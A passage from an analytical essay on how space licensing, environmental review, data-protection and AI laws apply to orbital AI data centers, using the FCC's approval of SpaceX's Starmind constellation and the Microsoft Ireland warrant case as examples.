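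The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also coordinates the use of frequencies and orbits between countries. A government files the frequencies and orbits that its operators want, the ITU publishes the filing, and governments with earlier filings can insist on protection from interference. The ITU does not license satellites, fine their operators or decide what a satellite may compute. It sets deadlines to stop governments from reserving frequencies that nobody uses. For a large constellation, the operator must have one satellite working within seven years of the filing. It must then deploy 10 percent of the constellation within two years of that deadline, 50 percent within five years and all of it within seven.

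### The Starmind case

SpaceX submitted its application for orbital data centers to the FCC on January 30, 2026. Five days later, the FCC opened the application for comment, with objections due by March 6. The notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes SpaceX's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star.

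Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), the concerns included collisions, satellites that fail before their operators can dispose of them, and casualties from falling debris. Amazon also doubted that SpaceX could launch the whole constellation. Carr publicly rejected that criticism in March, while the application was still pending, and suggested that Amazon focus on its own launches.

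SpaceX answered the objections on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), one of the objectors, replied a week later that SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering" without addressing them. SpaceX offered more on debris, promising to test its satellites at low altitude, where a dead one soon falls back into the atmosphere, before raising them to their final orbits.

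The FCC approved the constellation on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273. "DA" stands for delegated authority, meaning that staff issued the order without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents generally have to ask the full commission to review such an order before they can challenge it in court.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines:

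- one satellite by November 25, 2033
- 10 percent of the total by November 25, 2035
- 50 percent by November 25, 2038
- the remainder by November 25, 2040

The intervals match the ITU's. SpaceX needs no working satellite for the first seven years and only one for the next two, but the last deadline is much harder to meet. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to add 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day. Missing a milestone would invalidate the authorization, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that the first satellite is working properly.

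The FCC authorized SpaceX to use orbits up to about 1,000 kilometers, but accepted its debris plan only for satellites below 600. SpaceX must apply again with a final plan before using the higher orbits. It had asked to move old satellites from those heights into other orbits around the Earth or the Sun, instead of following the usual rule of letting them burn up in the atmosphere, but the FCC found that it had not provided enough information for a decision. This account comes from *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics that wrongly includes the rival operator OneWeb in its headline. The article also reports that SpaceX must keep to its ITU filing, avoid interfering with government systems between 28.6 and 29.1 gigahertz, and report near-collisions twice a year.

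Smith reports that when the FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind, it had approved none of the company's competitors. Three of them, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space, have applied for constellations that together would be about a sixth the size of Starmind. The website that carries the Center for Space Environmentalism's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026) also lists comments on plans by another company, Orbital Compute.

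### What the FCC left out

The order found that Starmind "serves the public interest", but the FCC dismissed objections on subjects it said it had no authority over, including effects on the environment and on astronomy, according to WBJB's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). It took a similar approach earlier in the year to a satellite designed to reflect sunlight onto the Earth. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC actions signal narrower reviews for commercial space activities* (2026) reports that the FCC declined to settle objections about astronomy and aviation safety in that case because many of them fell outside communications licensing.

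A narrow reading of the FCC's powers is defensible, and Babin and Lofgren want an even narrower one. But the FCC applied it unevenly. Its announcement praised Starmind for strengthening American AI, although that, like protecting the night sky, is not a radio matter. The astronomers argue that the FCC should consider their telescopes because no other licensing agency can. On optical astronomy, the FCC accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, which funds many observatories. The astronomers complain in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) that the license does not formally require this coordination.

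None of the reported conditions concerns the computing. SpaceX does not have to tell the FCC which AI models it runs, who its customers are or how much computing each one buys.

The FAA comes closest to checking what an orbital data center will compute. Before a launch, it reviews the payload for risks to public safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations, and the applicant must describe what the payload will do in orbit. The FAA does not review what the FCC or Commerce already regulates. Since neither agency licenses computing in orbit, the FAA could in principle block a data center's launch because of the work it would do. But the FAA's rule sets no standard for judging a model or a customer, and after the launch an operator can load a different model without going back to the FAA.

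The United States therefore supervises the satellite's radio use and collision risk but does not review the AI on board. This supervision may still satisfy the Outer Space Treaty.

### The dispute over environmental review

The environmental objections depend on a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which has required federal agencies since 1970 to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions" before taking them. An agency that finds serious harm may still go ahead, as long as it has done the study.

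The FCC has long presumed that its licenses do little environmental harm. Since 1986 it has not required detailed environmental assessments of satellites by default, though opponents could petition for one or sue, according to Pirate Wires' *FCC eliminates environmental review space tech*. In August 2025, in *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2025), the FCC proposed excluding operations in space from NEPA altogether, arguing that they are extraterritorial. Congress had amended NEPA in 2023 to exempt activities "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States".

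In *FCC should declare NEPA doesn't apply to outer space activities*, the Washington think tank TechFreedom argues for excluding space activities from NEPA. It points out that Congress passed the law a few months after the Apollo 11 Moon landing and could easily have mentioned space, but did not. In earlier comments to the FCC, TechFreedom (2025) also cited the presumption against extraterritoriality and the need to compete with China.

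In July 2026 the environmental legal organization Earthjustice, acting for a coalition, asked the FCC to pause all applications for orbital data centers and carry out a programmatic review, a single study of their combined effects. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital data centers could put National Environmental Policy Act to the test* (2026) lists launches, reentries, debris, light pollution and astronomy as subjects of the review. Studying one constellation at a time could miss much of the combined effect, because all the operators affect the same sky and atmosphere.

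In September the FCC published a draft final order, also called *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), which declares that launching, deploying and operating satellites are not major federal actions. *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted on September 30 to exempt space activities. Eight weeks later, the FCC approved Starmind without an environmental review. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes Jan Hasselman, an attorney at Earthjustice, as saying the FCC had "ignored the law".

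The FCC can license satellites and call their operation extraterritorial without contradicting itself, because a state can have jurisdiction over something and choose not to apply a particular law to it. Congress could therefore let the FCC license satellites and exempt them from NEPA. The difficulty is in the wording of the exemption that Congress passed.

That exemption applies only if the effects are "entirely" outside the United States. SpaceX launches from Texas and Florida. Sunlight reflected from the satellites reaches telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii, and satellites that burn up on reentry leave metal particles in an atmosphere that Americans share. The FCC itself considers casualty risk, the chance that falling debris will hurt someone on the ground. It would have difficulty arguing that all the effects of a million satellites are outside the United States. Even the effects in orbit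 may not qualify for the exemption, because American satellites there remain under American jurisdiction.

A case about Antarctica also weakens the appeal to the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* (1993), a federal appeals court held that NEPA applied to the National Science Foundation's plan to burn food waste at McMurdo Station. The court reasoned that NEPA regulates how officials make decisions, and that officials had made this one in the United States. It added that Antarctica has no sovereign whose laws NEPA could conflict with. Where the effects occur matters more since the 2023 amendment to NEPA, but this doesn't help the FCC if some of them occur in the United States.

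The FCC has better arguments against environmental review. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of environmental studies, and held that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project. So the FCC could argue that rocket exhaust is the FAA's concern. It could also argue that licensing a private satellite involves too little federal control to count as a federal action. But the draft order keeps environmental review for tall radio towers partly because the FCC controls them more, and the FCC seems to control Starmind's orbits, disposal and timetable at least as closely.

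The draft's evidence that FCC decisions do little harm is also mostly about towers. In one six-month period, only 51 of 6,452 applications to register a tower required an assessment. Although this is good evidence about towers, it is of little use in judging whether a million satellites would do harm.

A court may never decide the point. In 2022, an appeals court dismissed Viasat's environmental challenge to changes in SpaceX's Starlink network because Viasat had not shown the kind of injury that would let it sue under NEPA. Astronomers with observatories to protect might be able to show such an injury. The FAA has proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental laws for some launch and reentry licenses. If it does, much of the remaining federal review of these constellations could also disappear.

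### A certificate for novel activities

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize space activities that the Outer Space Treaty covers but existing U.S. rules do not clearly govern. Repairing satellites and manufacturing in orbit are the usual examples. In July 2026 Commerce's Office of Space Commerce issued a "call for interest" in certifying novel activities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

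Orbital computing could qualify for a Commerce certificate because no current license covers the computing, but Commerce could also decide that a satellite's FCC license is regulation enough. Even if orbital computing qualifies, Commerce could issue a certificate without examining the AI. The president's order was meant to make approvals faster and more predictable, and companies would value a certificate mainly as proof that their government had authorized them. Commerce would probably also need a new statute to require certification. Babin introduced a bill in 2023 that would have created a certification system at Commerce, but Congress did not pass it.

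### China's approvals

China has regulated commercial space mainly through ministerial rules. Under measures dating from 2002, a company needs a government permit for a civil launch project, and the project must not endanger national security. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology separately licenses radio frequencies. These formal rules resemble those of the United States, which also licenses launch and radio separately.

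The Zhejiang provincial government backed the founding of Zhejiang Lab, one of the two organizations behind the Three-Body constellation, so Chinese authorities can influence the project as sponsors as well as regulators.

In December 2025, China also filed with the ITU for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. A filing reserves a place in the queue for frequencies and does not authorize a launch. It describes orbits and radio signals, so it does not show whether the satellites would relay messages or run AI models.

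### The EU Space Act

In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would apply directly to American and other foreign operators offering space services in the EU, as well as to European ones. It covers safety, cybersecurity and environmental sustainability. A foreign operator would have to join an EU register, unless the Commission had recognized its home country's rules as equivalent.

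The EU's jurisdiction under the act depends on access to the European market. The EU has no power over a satellite on the American registry, but it can keep the satellite's operator from selling to Europeans, so an operator with no European customers could ignore the act.

The draft would fill some of the gaps the FCC leaves. Operators would have to calculate the environmental footprint of their missions and limit light and radio pollution, and the largest constellations would face additional duties. But the draft's cybersecurity rules protect the satellite and its links, and do not require an assessment of the AI models on board.

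The American government objected that some of the act's provisions "appear targeted specifically against U.S. companies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking Comment on U.S. Firms' Access to Foreign Satellite Markets* (2026). It also wanted Europe to accept FCC approval without further checks. That would be a large concession if Europe wants environmental reviews, because the FCC does not conduct them. A later draft from the Danish government, which then chaired negotiations among the member states, addressed some American concerns. The act was still under negotiation in April 2026.

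### The FCC's plan to mirror foreign rules

Carr responded by threatening to reciprocate. In March 2026 the FCC asked whether foreign governments were treating American satellite companies fairly, and Carr told Politico that if they were not, the FCC would "mirror the regulatory approach that Europe wants to take."

Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Should be Slow to Block U.S. Market Access, Satellite Companies Say* (2026) reports that most of the companies that answered urged restraint. The French operator Eutelsat warned that retaliating against a law that did not yet exist could push the EU toward the protectionism the FCC feared. SpaceX was somewhat more willing to see the FCC act, but only as much as needed to change foreign governments' minds. It has a good deal to lose from retaliation because its satellites circle the whole Earth and earn more if it can sell service everywhere.

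On November 24, the day before the Starmind approval, Carr announced that the commissioners would vote in December on a proposal to restrict foreign satellite companies in the same ways that their home countries restrict American ones. Copying the EU's environmental rules would be awkward, because the FCC would have to review foreign operators' applications for effects it considers outside its authority when SpaceX applies. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the proposal seeks comment on the idea, so a vote in favor would only start a consultation, and any restrictions would require another vote.

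## Which AI and data rules depend on where the computer is?

The agencies that license satellites pay little attention to the computing on board, so most limits on that computing come from general laws on AI and data. Whether those laws apply in orbit depends on their connecting factors, which are the facts that bring a company or activity under a law. For example, a rule about companies that sell in France covers them wherever they keep their computers, but a satellite falls outside a rule about buildings in Virginia.

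The two most important laws here are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and its AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems and the models behind them. The table sorts these and other rules by connecting factor.

| Connecting factor | Examples | What changes in orbit | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the building | Planning permission, local moratoria, power and water rules | They no longer cover the computer, but still cover ground stations | Settled |
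| Place of storage | Data-localization laws in India, Russia and China | Storage in orbit probably breaks them | Argued for satellites on the country's own registry |
| Place of copying | Copyright | Unclear whose law covers copies made on board | Open |
| Developer | Frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | Nothing | Mostly settled |
| Company's base | GDPR Article 3(1), AI Act Article 2(1)(b) | Nothing | Settled |
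| Market | GDPR Article 3(2), AI Act Article 2(1)(a) | Nothing | Settled |
| Residence of people affected | US state laws on data breaches | Nothing | Mostly settled |
| Place where output is used | AI Act Article 2(1)(c) | Nothing | Accidental use is argued |
| Total training computation | AI Act's 10²⁵ presumption | The count is the same but harder to check | Settled |
| Recipient's location | GDPR rules on transfers abroad | Nothing, if the operator is outside Europe | Open for European operators of foreign-registered satellites |
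| Satellite's registration | GDPR Article 3(3), draft EU Space Act Article 27 | European rules may apply on board | Argued |

### Rules about the site

A data center on the ground needs planning permission, a grid connection and usually a supply of water. In October 2026, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on new data centers, Data Center Dynamics reported. Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction* points out that orbital data centers avoid many of these land-use, water and siting problems. Their ground stations, factories and launch sites still need permits.

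The people these rules protect lose little when the computer is moved elsewhere. A town restricts data centers because they make noise, use water and strain the grid, and a satellite does none of these things in the town.

Some site rules also require operators to disclose information. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must publish figures on their energy and water use, but only if the data center is on a member state's territory. An operator that moved its data center to orbit would no longer have to publish these figures under that law.

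One American rule on AI also depended on whether the computers were in the same building. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report very large computing clusters to the government, and defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Satellites flying a kilometer apart might not have counted as co-located, even if the links between them were fast enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers who reuse its definition could accidentally leave out orbital data centers.

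### Data-localization laws

A data-localization law requires companies to keep certain data inside the country. Governments that want data stored domestically often worry about depending on computers abroad. For example, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reports that India's 2020 data center policy emphasizes hosting data centers domestically to protect national interests.

Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. Guidance from 2019 allows processing abroad, but the company must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. Suppose again that an American company's US-registered satellite runs an AI model for a French client with customers in India, and that the client handles payments. The satellite could check a payment for fraud, but it could not keep the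 record. Although the rule does not mention satellites, its ban on storage outside India covers a satellite in orbit.

Russia has a similar rule for databases of its citizens' personal data. China has one for operators of critical infrastructure and for companies that handle personal information on a large scale.

*Legal Issues for Data Professionals*, by the New York lawyers Tanenbaum and Rosenberg, warns that a customer may break cross-border rules if its AI supplier processes regulated data in orbit, because a satellite is in no country's territory. The warning is fair for laws that require data to be stored in the home country, but less accurate for the GDPR, which they also list, because the GDPR lets data leave Europe under certain conditions.

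Whether a satellite on India's registry would count as "in India" is debatable. India would have jurisdiction and control over the satellite, and its regulators might accept that as enough. But outer space is not Indian territory, so a company that relied on this argument would be taking a risk. The Reserve Bank could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment.

Floating data centers raise the same difficulty. *Computing at Sea* (2026) proposes that operators send regulated data to compliant countries and use offshore sites for AI training, rendering and archives. Orbital operators could divide their work similarly, but today's satellites are least suited to large-scale training.

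### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright law is territorial too, since each country's law generally covers copying within its borders. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator trained on Getty's pictures. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any of the training had taken place in Britain.

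A developer that trained a model in orbit could try the same defense in every country, but it would rarely escape copyright law completely. It would have to collect the data on the ground before sending it up, and local law covers the copies it makes there. The law of the state where the spacecraft is registered would most naturally apply to copies made on board. In the United States even this is doubtful, because Congress has expressly extended patent law, but not copyright law, to American spacecraft.

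The AI Act regulates access to the EU market, regardless of where the computer is. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to a recital, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the model was trained.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. The definition doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a San Francisco company that trained its model on satellites would have the same duties as one that used a data center in Oregon.

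New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The word "operating" could refer to the computer's location, but a model that runs in orbit for users in Brooklyn is still deployed in New York. The Illinois law also regulates developers.

These laws do not cover companies that only rent out computers. If the French client trained a very large model on American satellites, the client would be the developer, and the American company would have no duties under SB 53. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train such a model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

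State data breach laws depend instead on where the people affected by a breach live. In New York and California, for example, a company must notify affected residents even if its headquarters are elsewhere (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026, *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*). Giannoni-Crystal expects the same to hold for data on a satellite. Bloomberg Law's *With Low-Earth Orbit Data Centers, Privacy Risks Go Beyond Space* also predicts that many state privacy laws will apply in some form.

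### The EU AI Act

Article 2(1) of the AI Act begins with three groups of companies:

- (a) providers, which develop an AI system or general-purpose model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based
- (b) deployers, which use an AI system in their work, if they are based or located in the EU
- (c) providers and deployers outside the EU, if the output of their AI system is used in the EU

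The French client is a deployer under (b), even though its customers are in India and the computer is in orbit. The American company is a provider under (a) if it supplies its own model to the client. If the client brings its own model and only rents the computer, the American company is neither a provider nor a deployer, and the act gives it no duties as a host.

Paragraph (c) applies when a European company gets its results from abroad, and the location of the computer does not matter. If an Indian firm runs an AI system on a satellite to score job applicants and an employer in Lyon uses the scores, the Indian firm is subject to the act. A recital limits this to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article itself omits the word "intended", so lawyers can argue about whether the act covers output that reaches Europe by accident.

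The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The provider must also secure the model's physical infrastructure, which would presumably include satellites.

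The count is cumulative and includes computation done anywhere. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations in Texas and 5 × 10²⁴ in orbit, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. Current satellites are far from reaching the threshold on their own. The single H100 chip that Starcloud launched can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so it would need about 800 years to reach 10²⁵.

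### The GDPR and the French client

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the running example, the French client is the controller, and the American company is its processor because it runs the model on the client's instructions.

Article 3(1) applies the GDPR to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets this rule in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019). The guidelines are influential but do not bind courts. The client's office in France is an establishment, so the GDPR covers its use of the Indian customers' data. According to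 the guidelines, the GDPR also covers a French car-sharing app with customers only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

The GDPR does not automatically cover an American company that processes data for a French client, but the client must bind the company by contract to protect the data. The regulation could apply to the company directly if it had a sales office in Paris. The European Data Protection Board says that even one employee can count as an establishment, as long as the arrangement is stable and the processing is connected to that person's work.

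Article 3(2) covers companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior there. If the American company sold its own chatbot to people in France and charged them in euros, it would have to comply. The rule depends on where the users are, regardless of their citizenship. In one of the EDPB's examples, the GDPR does not apply to a Taiwanese bank that does business only in Taiwan, even though some of its customers are German citizens.

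A company that only stores data can also come under Article 3(2). The guidelines describe an American health app with users in the EU that keeps its data with an American cloud provider. Both companies are subject to the GDPR for that data. An orbital operator that stored the data would be subject to it in the same way as the cloud provider, even if it had never dealt with a European.

These parts of the GDPR are settled in that the text and the guidelines agree, and neither makes the rules depend on where the computer is. No court has yet applied these rules to a satellite.

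### Ships, embassies and satellites

Article 3(3) is more open to argument. It extends the GDPR to controllers outside the EU that process data "in a place where Member State law applies by virtue of public international law". For example, the EDPB says the Dutch consulate in Jamaica has to follow the GDPR when it recruits local staff. The GDPR also covers guest data used to plan entertainment on a German cruise ship in international waters, because the ship is registered in Germany.

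Giannoni-Crystal argues that a satellite on a member state's registry is in the same position as the ship, because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives that state jurisdiction and control over it. She also points to the European module of the International Space Station. She acknowledges that the EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 3(3).

The analogy between satellites and ships is good but incomplete. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty lets France apply its law on board a French satellite, but Article 3(3) of the GDPR covers only places where a member state's law does apply. The recital on Article 3(3) gives only two examples of such places, diplomatic missions and consulates.

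This doesn't affect the running example, because the satellite is on the US registry. It would matter to an American company that put its satellite on Luxembourg's registry and used it to process Indians' data for its own purposes. If Giannoni-Crystal is right, the GDPR would apply to that data because of the registration alone.

Registration would also matter under the draft EU Space Act. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe Article 27 as allowing companies to supply "space-based data" in the EU only if it comes from satellites on the EU's own register. The definition of such data appears to cover anything received from outer space, so it might include an AI model's answers, although the drafters were probably thinking of satellite images and signals.

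### Is sending data to the satellite a transfer abroad?

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to a "third country", meaning one outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company may send data to a third country if the European Commission has found that country's data protection adequate. Otherwise, the company usually needs safeguards, such as standard contract terms that the Commission has approved.

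The GDPR doesn't define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must be met:

1. The sender is subject to the GDPR for that processing.
2. It discloses the data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor.
3. The recipient is "geographically in a third country", whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

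The French client is subject to the GDPR, and it sends the data to a separate company in Texas. Sending the data to the satellite is therefore a transfer to the United States. It doesn't matter that outer space is not a country, because the recipient is the company in Texas.

Several commentators treat the question as less settled. Lupi and de Sá e Frade say only that operators must consider whether processing on a satellite registered outside the EU is a transfer, and add that the safeguards may be a poor fit for automated processing in real time. The Disruptive Competition Project, in *Space-based Data Centers*, asks whether the EU will look to the country that licenses the satellite. The software vendor Data and More argues that sending data to a US-registered satellite operated by an American company is clearly a transfer. The vendor is right about the result, but the result doesn't depend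 on the registration. Under the EDPB's test, sending data to the Texas company's satellite would be a transfer even if the satellite were on the French registry.

The difficult case is a French operator with a satellite on the American registry. The United States has jurisdiction and control over the satellite, but the recipient of the data is in France, so there is no transfer under the EDPB's wording. The closest example in the guidelines is a Danish company that hires an EU subsidiary of a foreign group. Foreign authorities may demand the data from the subsidiary, but a transfer happens only if the subsidiary complies. In that example, however, all the processing takes place inside the EU. A court could decide that data on an American satellite needs the same protection as data in America, since the transfer rules exist to guard against foreign governments' access. But the EDPB's wording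 is the better guide until a court or the EDPB addresses satellites.

If the French client operated the satellite itself and gave no other company access, there would be no transfer, regardless of where the satellite was registered. The EDPB likewise finds no transfer when a Polish employee opens company files on a laptop abroad, because the data never leaves the company. A computer that the client owns but an American operator carries on its satellite is harder to classify. The EDPB's guidelines list "embedding a hard drive" among the ways of making data available, but they do not discuss a host that supplies power and cannot read the encrypted data.

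The client keeps its other duties even without a transfer. It must secure the data, consider the risk of access by foreign governments and normally tell people that it processes their data outside the EU. If that risk is too high, the processing may still be unlawful.

When satellites share a task, each step still depends on which company receives the data. Passing data between two satellites of one company is not a new transfer. If the American company passes data to a Japanese company's satellite, that is an onward transfer to Japan, which the Commission found adequate in 2019.

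### Was location always a stand-in?

Loring claims that existing frameworks have always used physical location as a "governance proxy" and that space removes the proxy entirely. LaRivee and Petit go further in an Atlantic Council paper, *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026). They argue that the space treaties cover objects that states launch, and since nobody launches data, no legal framework governs who owns it, how companies use it or where it goes.

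The GDPR is a counterexample to both claims. Loring lists the place of processing among the facts it depends on, but Article 3(1) expressly makes that place irrelevant. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR did cover foreign companies if they used equipment on EU territory, but the EU dropped that test in the GDPR. The space treaties have no rules on data ownership, as LaRivee and Petit say, but the GDPR limits what companies may do with personal data whoever owns it, and it applies to space companies like any others.

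Loring's own proposal also weakens his claim. He suggests basing jurisdiction on the country where the operator is incorporated and does most of its business. This would be a modest change for much of AI law, because California's frontier-AI law and Article 3(1) of the GDPR already depend on who the company is or where it is established.

His claim holds for planning rules, localization laws and copyright. He is also right in a more general sense, because rules about companies and markets depend on territory too, through where a company has its offices and customers. An operator with neither in Europe would mostly be outside European law, whether its computers were in orbit or on land outside Europe.

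### Checking what happened on board

A law can cover an operator even when the regulator cannot find out what its satellite did. Loring points out that nobody can inspect the hardware in person or confirm that the operator has deleted data. Tanenbaum and Rosenberg add that logs, training data and saved versions of a model might exist only in orbit, where a court cannot easily seize them.

How much it matters that inspectors can't easily reach a computer in orbit depends on what regulators need to check. They can test from the ground whether a model is dangerous, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to do so. The amount of computation used in training is harder to check. Regulators would rely mainly on the developer's records, though the number of satellites and the size of their solar panels set an upper limit. Deletion of data is even harder to verify, unless the operator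 encrypts the data and keeps the only key on the ground, where an inspector could watch the operator destroy it.

The GDPR's 72 hours for reporting a data breach start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Loring also asks how an operator could meet this deadline if the satellite were out of contact, but the loss of contact would delay the discovery without causing a missed deadline.

Much of the difficulty in enforcing these rules already exists on Earth. Data protection authorities have the power to enter a company's premises and examine its equipment, but a French official cannot use that power in Texas without American consent. In 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its processing. Giannoni-Crystal reports that app stores removed the app but the website stayed accessible, because the company had no presence in the EU and did not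 cooperate. The GDPR requires most such companies to appoint a representative in the EU. Regulators can send orders and fines to the representative, but according to the EDPB they cannot hold it liable in the company's place.

### Writing legal limits into the software

Some engineers want schedulers, the software that assigns work to satellites, to enforce legal limits automatically. *Clockwork* (2026), a paper on scheduling AI work in space data centers, reports that existing schedulers choose satellites mainly to keep delays short, and that parts of one AI task may need hardware on different satellites, so a single request could involve several operators.

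*From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* proposes "compliance-aware orchestration", in which the scheduler treats the law as a constraint alongside power and temperature. In simplified form, for each request r it would choose the satellite s that minimizes

cost(r, s) = a × delay + b × energy + c × risk of failure, where s must be in P(r)

The weights a, b and c reflect the operator's priorities, and P(r) is the set of satellites that the law permits for that request. The scheduler determines P(r) from a machine-readable policy attached to the data. The policy lists the permitted operators, the limits on cross-border transfers and the permitted storage locations.

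Suppose the French client sends a request and three satellites are free. One could answer in 40 milliseconds, but it belongs to an operator with which the client has no transfer safeguards. A Japanese satellite would take 60 milliseconds and the American company's own would take 90. If the other scheduling factors are equal, an ordinary scheduler picks the 40-millisecond satellite. A compliance-aware scheduler excludes that satellite, picks the Japanese one and records the choice in a log in which any later tampering can be detected.

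This would be useful when the rules are clear. An operator with thousands of satellites could not have a lawyer approve each request, and regulators could examine the log. But somebody has to answer the legal questions first. If nobody knows whether a French operator's satellite on the American registry is in a third country, the programmer has to guess, and the scheduler will apply that guess millions of times a day.

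A programmer could also encode the wrong fact, such as which territory a satellite is passing over. *Clockwork* mentions software that keeps an application available over a chosen area of the ground by handing it from one satellite to the next. An operator could use this software to keep European data on satellites above Europe, but passing over a territory has no legal effect.

Other legal tests require judgment. The GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees", and a lawyer has to weigh the processor's reliability and the foreign laws that bind it. Where two countries' rules conflict, P(r) may be empty. The software can then refuse the request, but it cannot decide which country's rules should prevail. It also cannot protect the data from a valid American court order to the operator, which would apply regardless of what the policy file contained.

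The log can show that nobody has altered an entry since the satellite recorded it, but a regulator would still need other evidence that the entry was true.

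## Who controls a data center abroad?

Governments have long sought evidence from computers abroad, and many data centers now have foreign operators. In these cases, whether the operator or the location matters more for jurisdiction in practice depends on what a government wants to do. To get a copy of the data, it needs jurisdiction over the company that controls the computers, but to shut them down against the company's will, it needs jurisdiction over the territory where they are located.

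### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that federal agents linked to drug trafficking. Agents served it on Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but withheld the emails because it kept them only in Dublin, in a data center run by a subsidiary.

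Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because it kept each account near the place where the user claimed to live, which reduced delays. It did not check the claim. According to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), staff in some of Microsoft's American offices could collect data from any of its servers in the world, so nobody had to go to Ireland to read the emails.

The two sides disagreed about what kind of order the warrant was. The government compared it to a subpoena, which requires a company to produce whatever it controls, and American courts had long enforced subpoenas for documents abroad. Microsoft answered that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 used the word "warrant", and that a warrant traditionally does not apply abroad. Two lower-court judges agreed with the government, and Microsoft then accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal.

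In July 2016, the appeals court ruled for Microsoft. It relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality and found no sign that Congress had meant these warrants to apply overseas.

One of the three judges, Lynch (2016), accepted the result but thought the government's case was stronger than his colleagues acknowledged. He pointed out that the customer's protection depended on a business decision, since Microsoft could move the emails back to the United States whenever it liked. An American could also gain the protection just by claiming to live abroad. He wrote that a warrant to search a building in Ireland would plainly be extraterritorial, but this order only required an American company to disclose emails it could already access. He urged Congress to update the law.

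Congress changed the law while the case was before the U.S. Supreme Court. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) became law on March 23, 2018, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. On April 17, the Court declared the case moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018), so it never decided which side was right about the old law.

### Possession, custody or control

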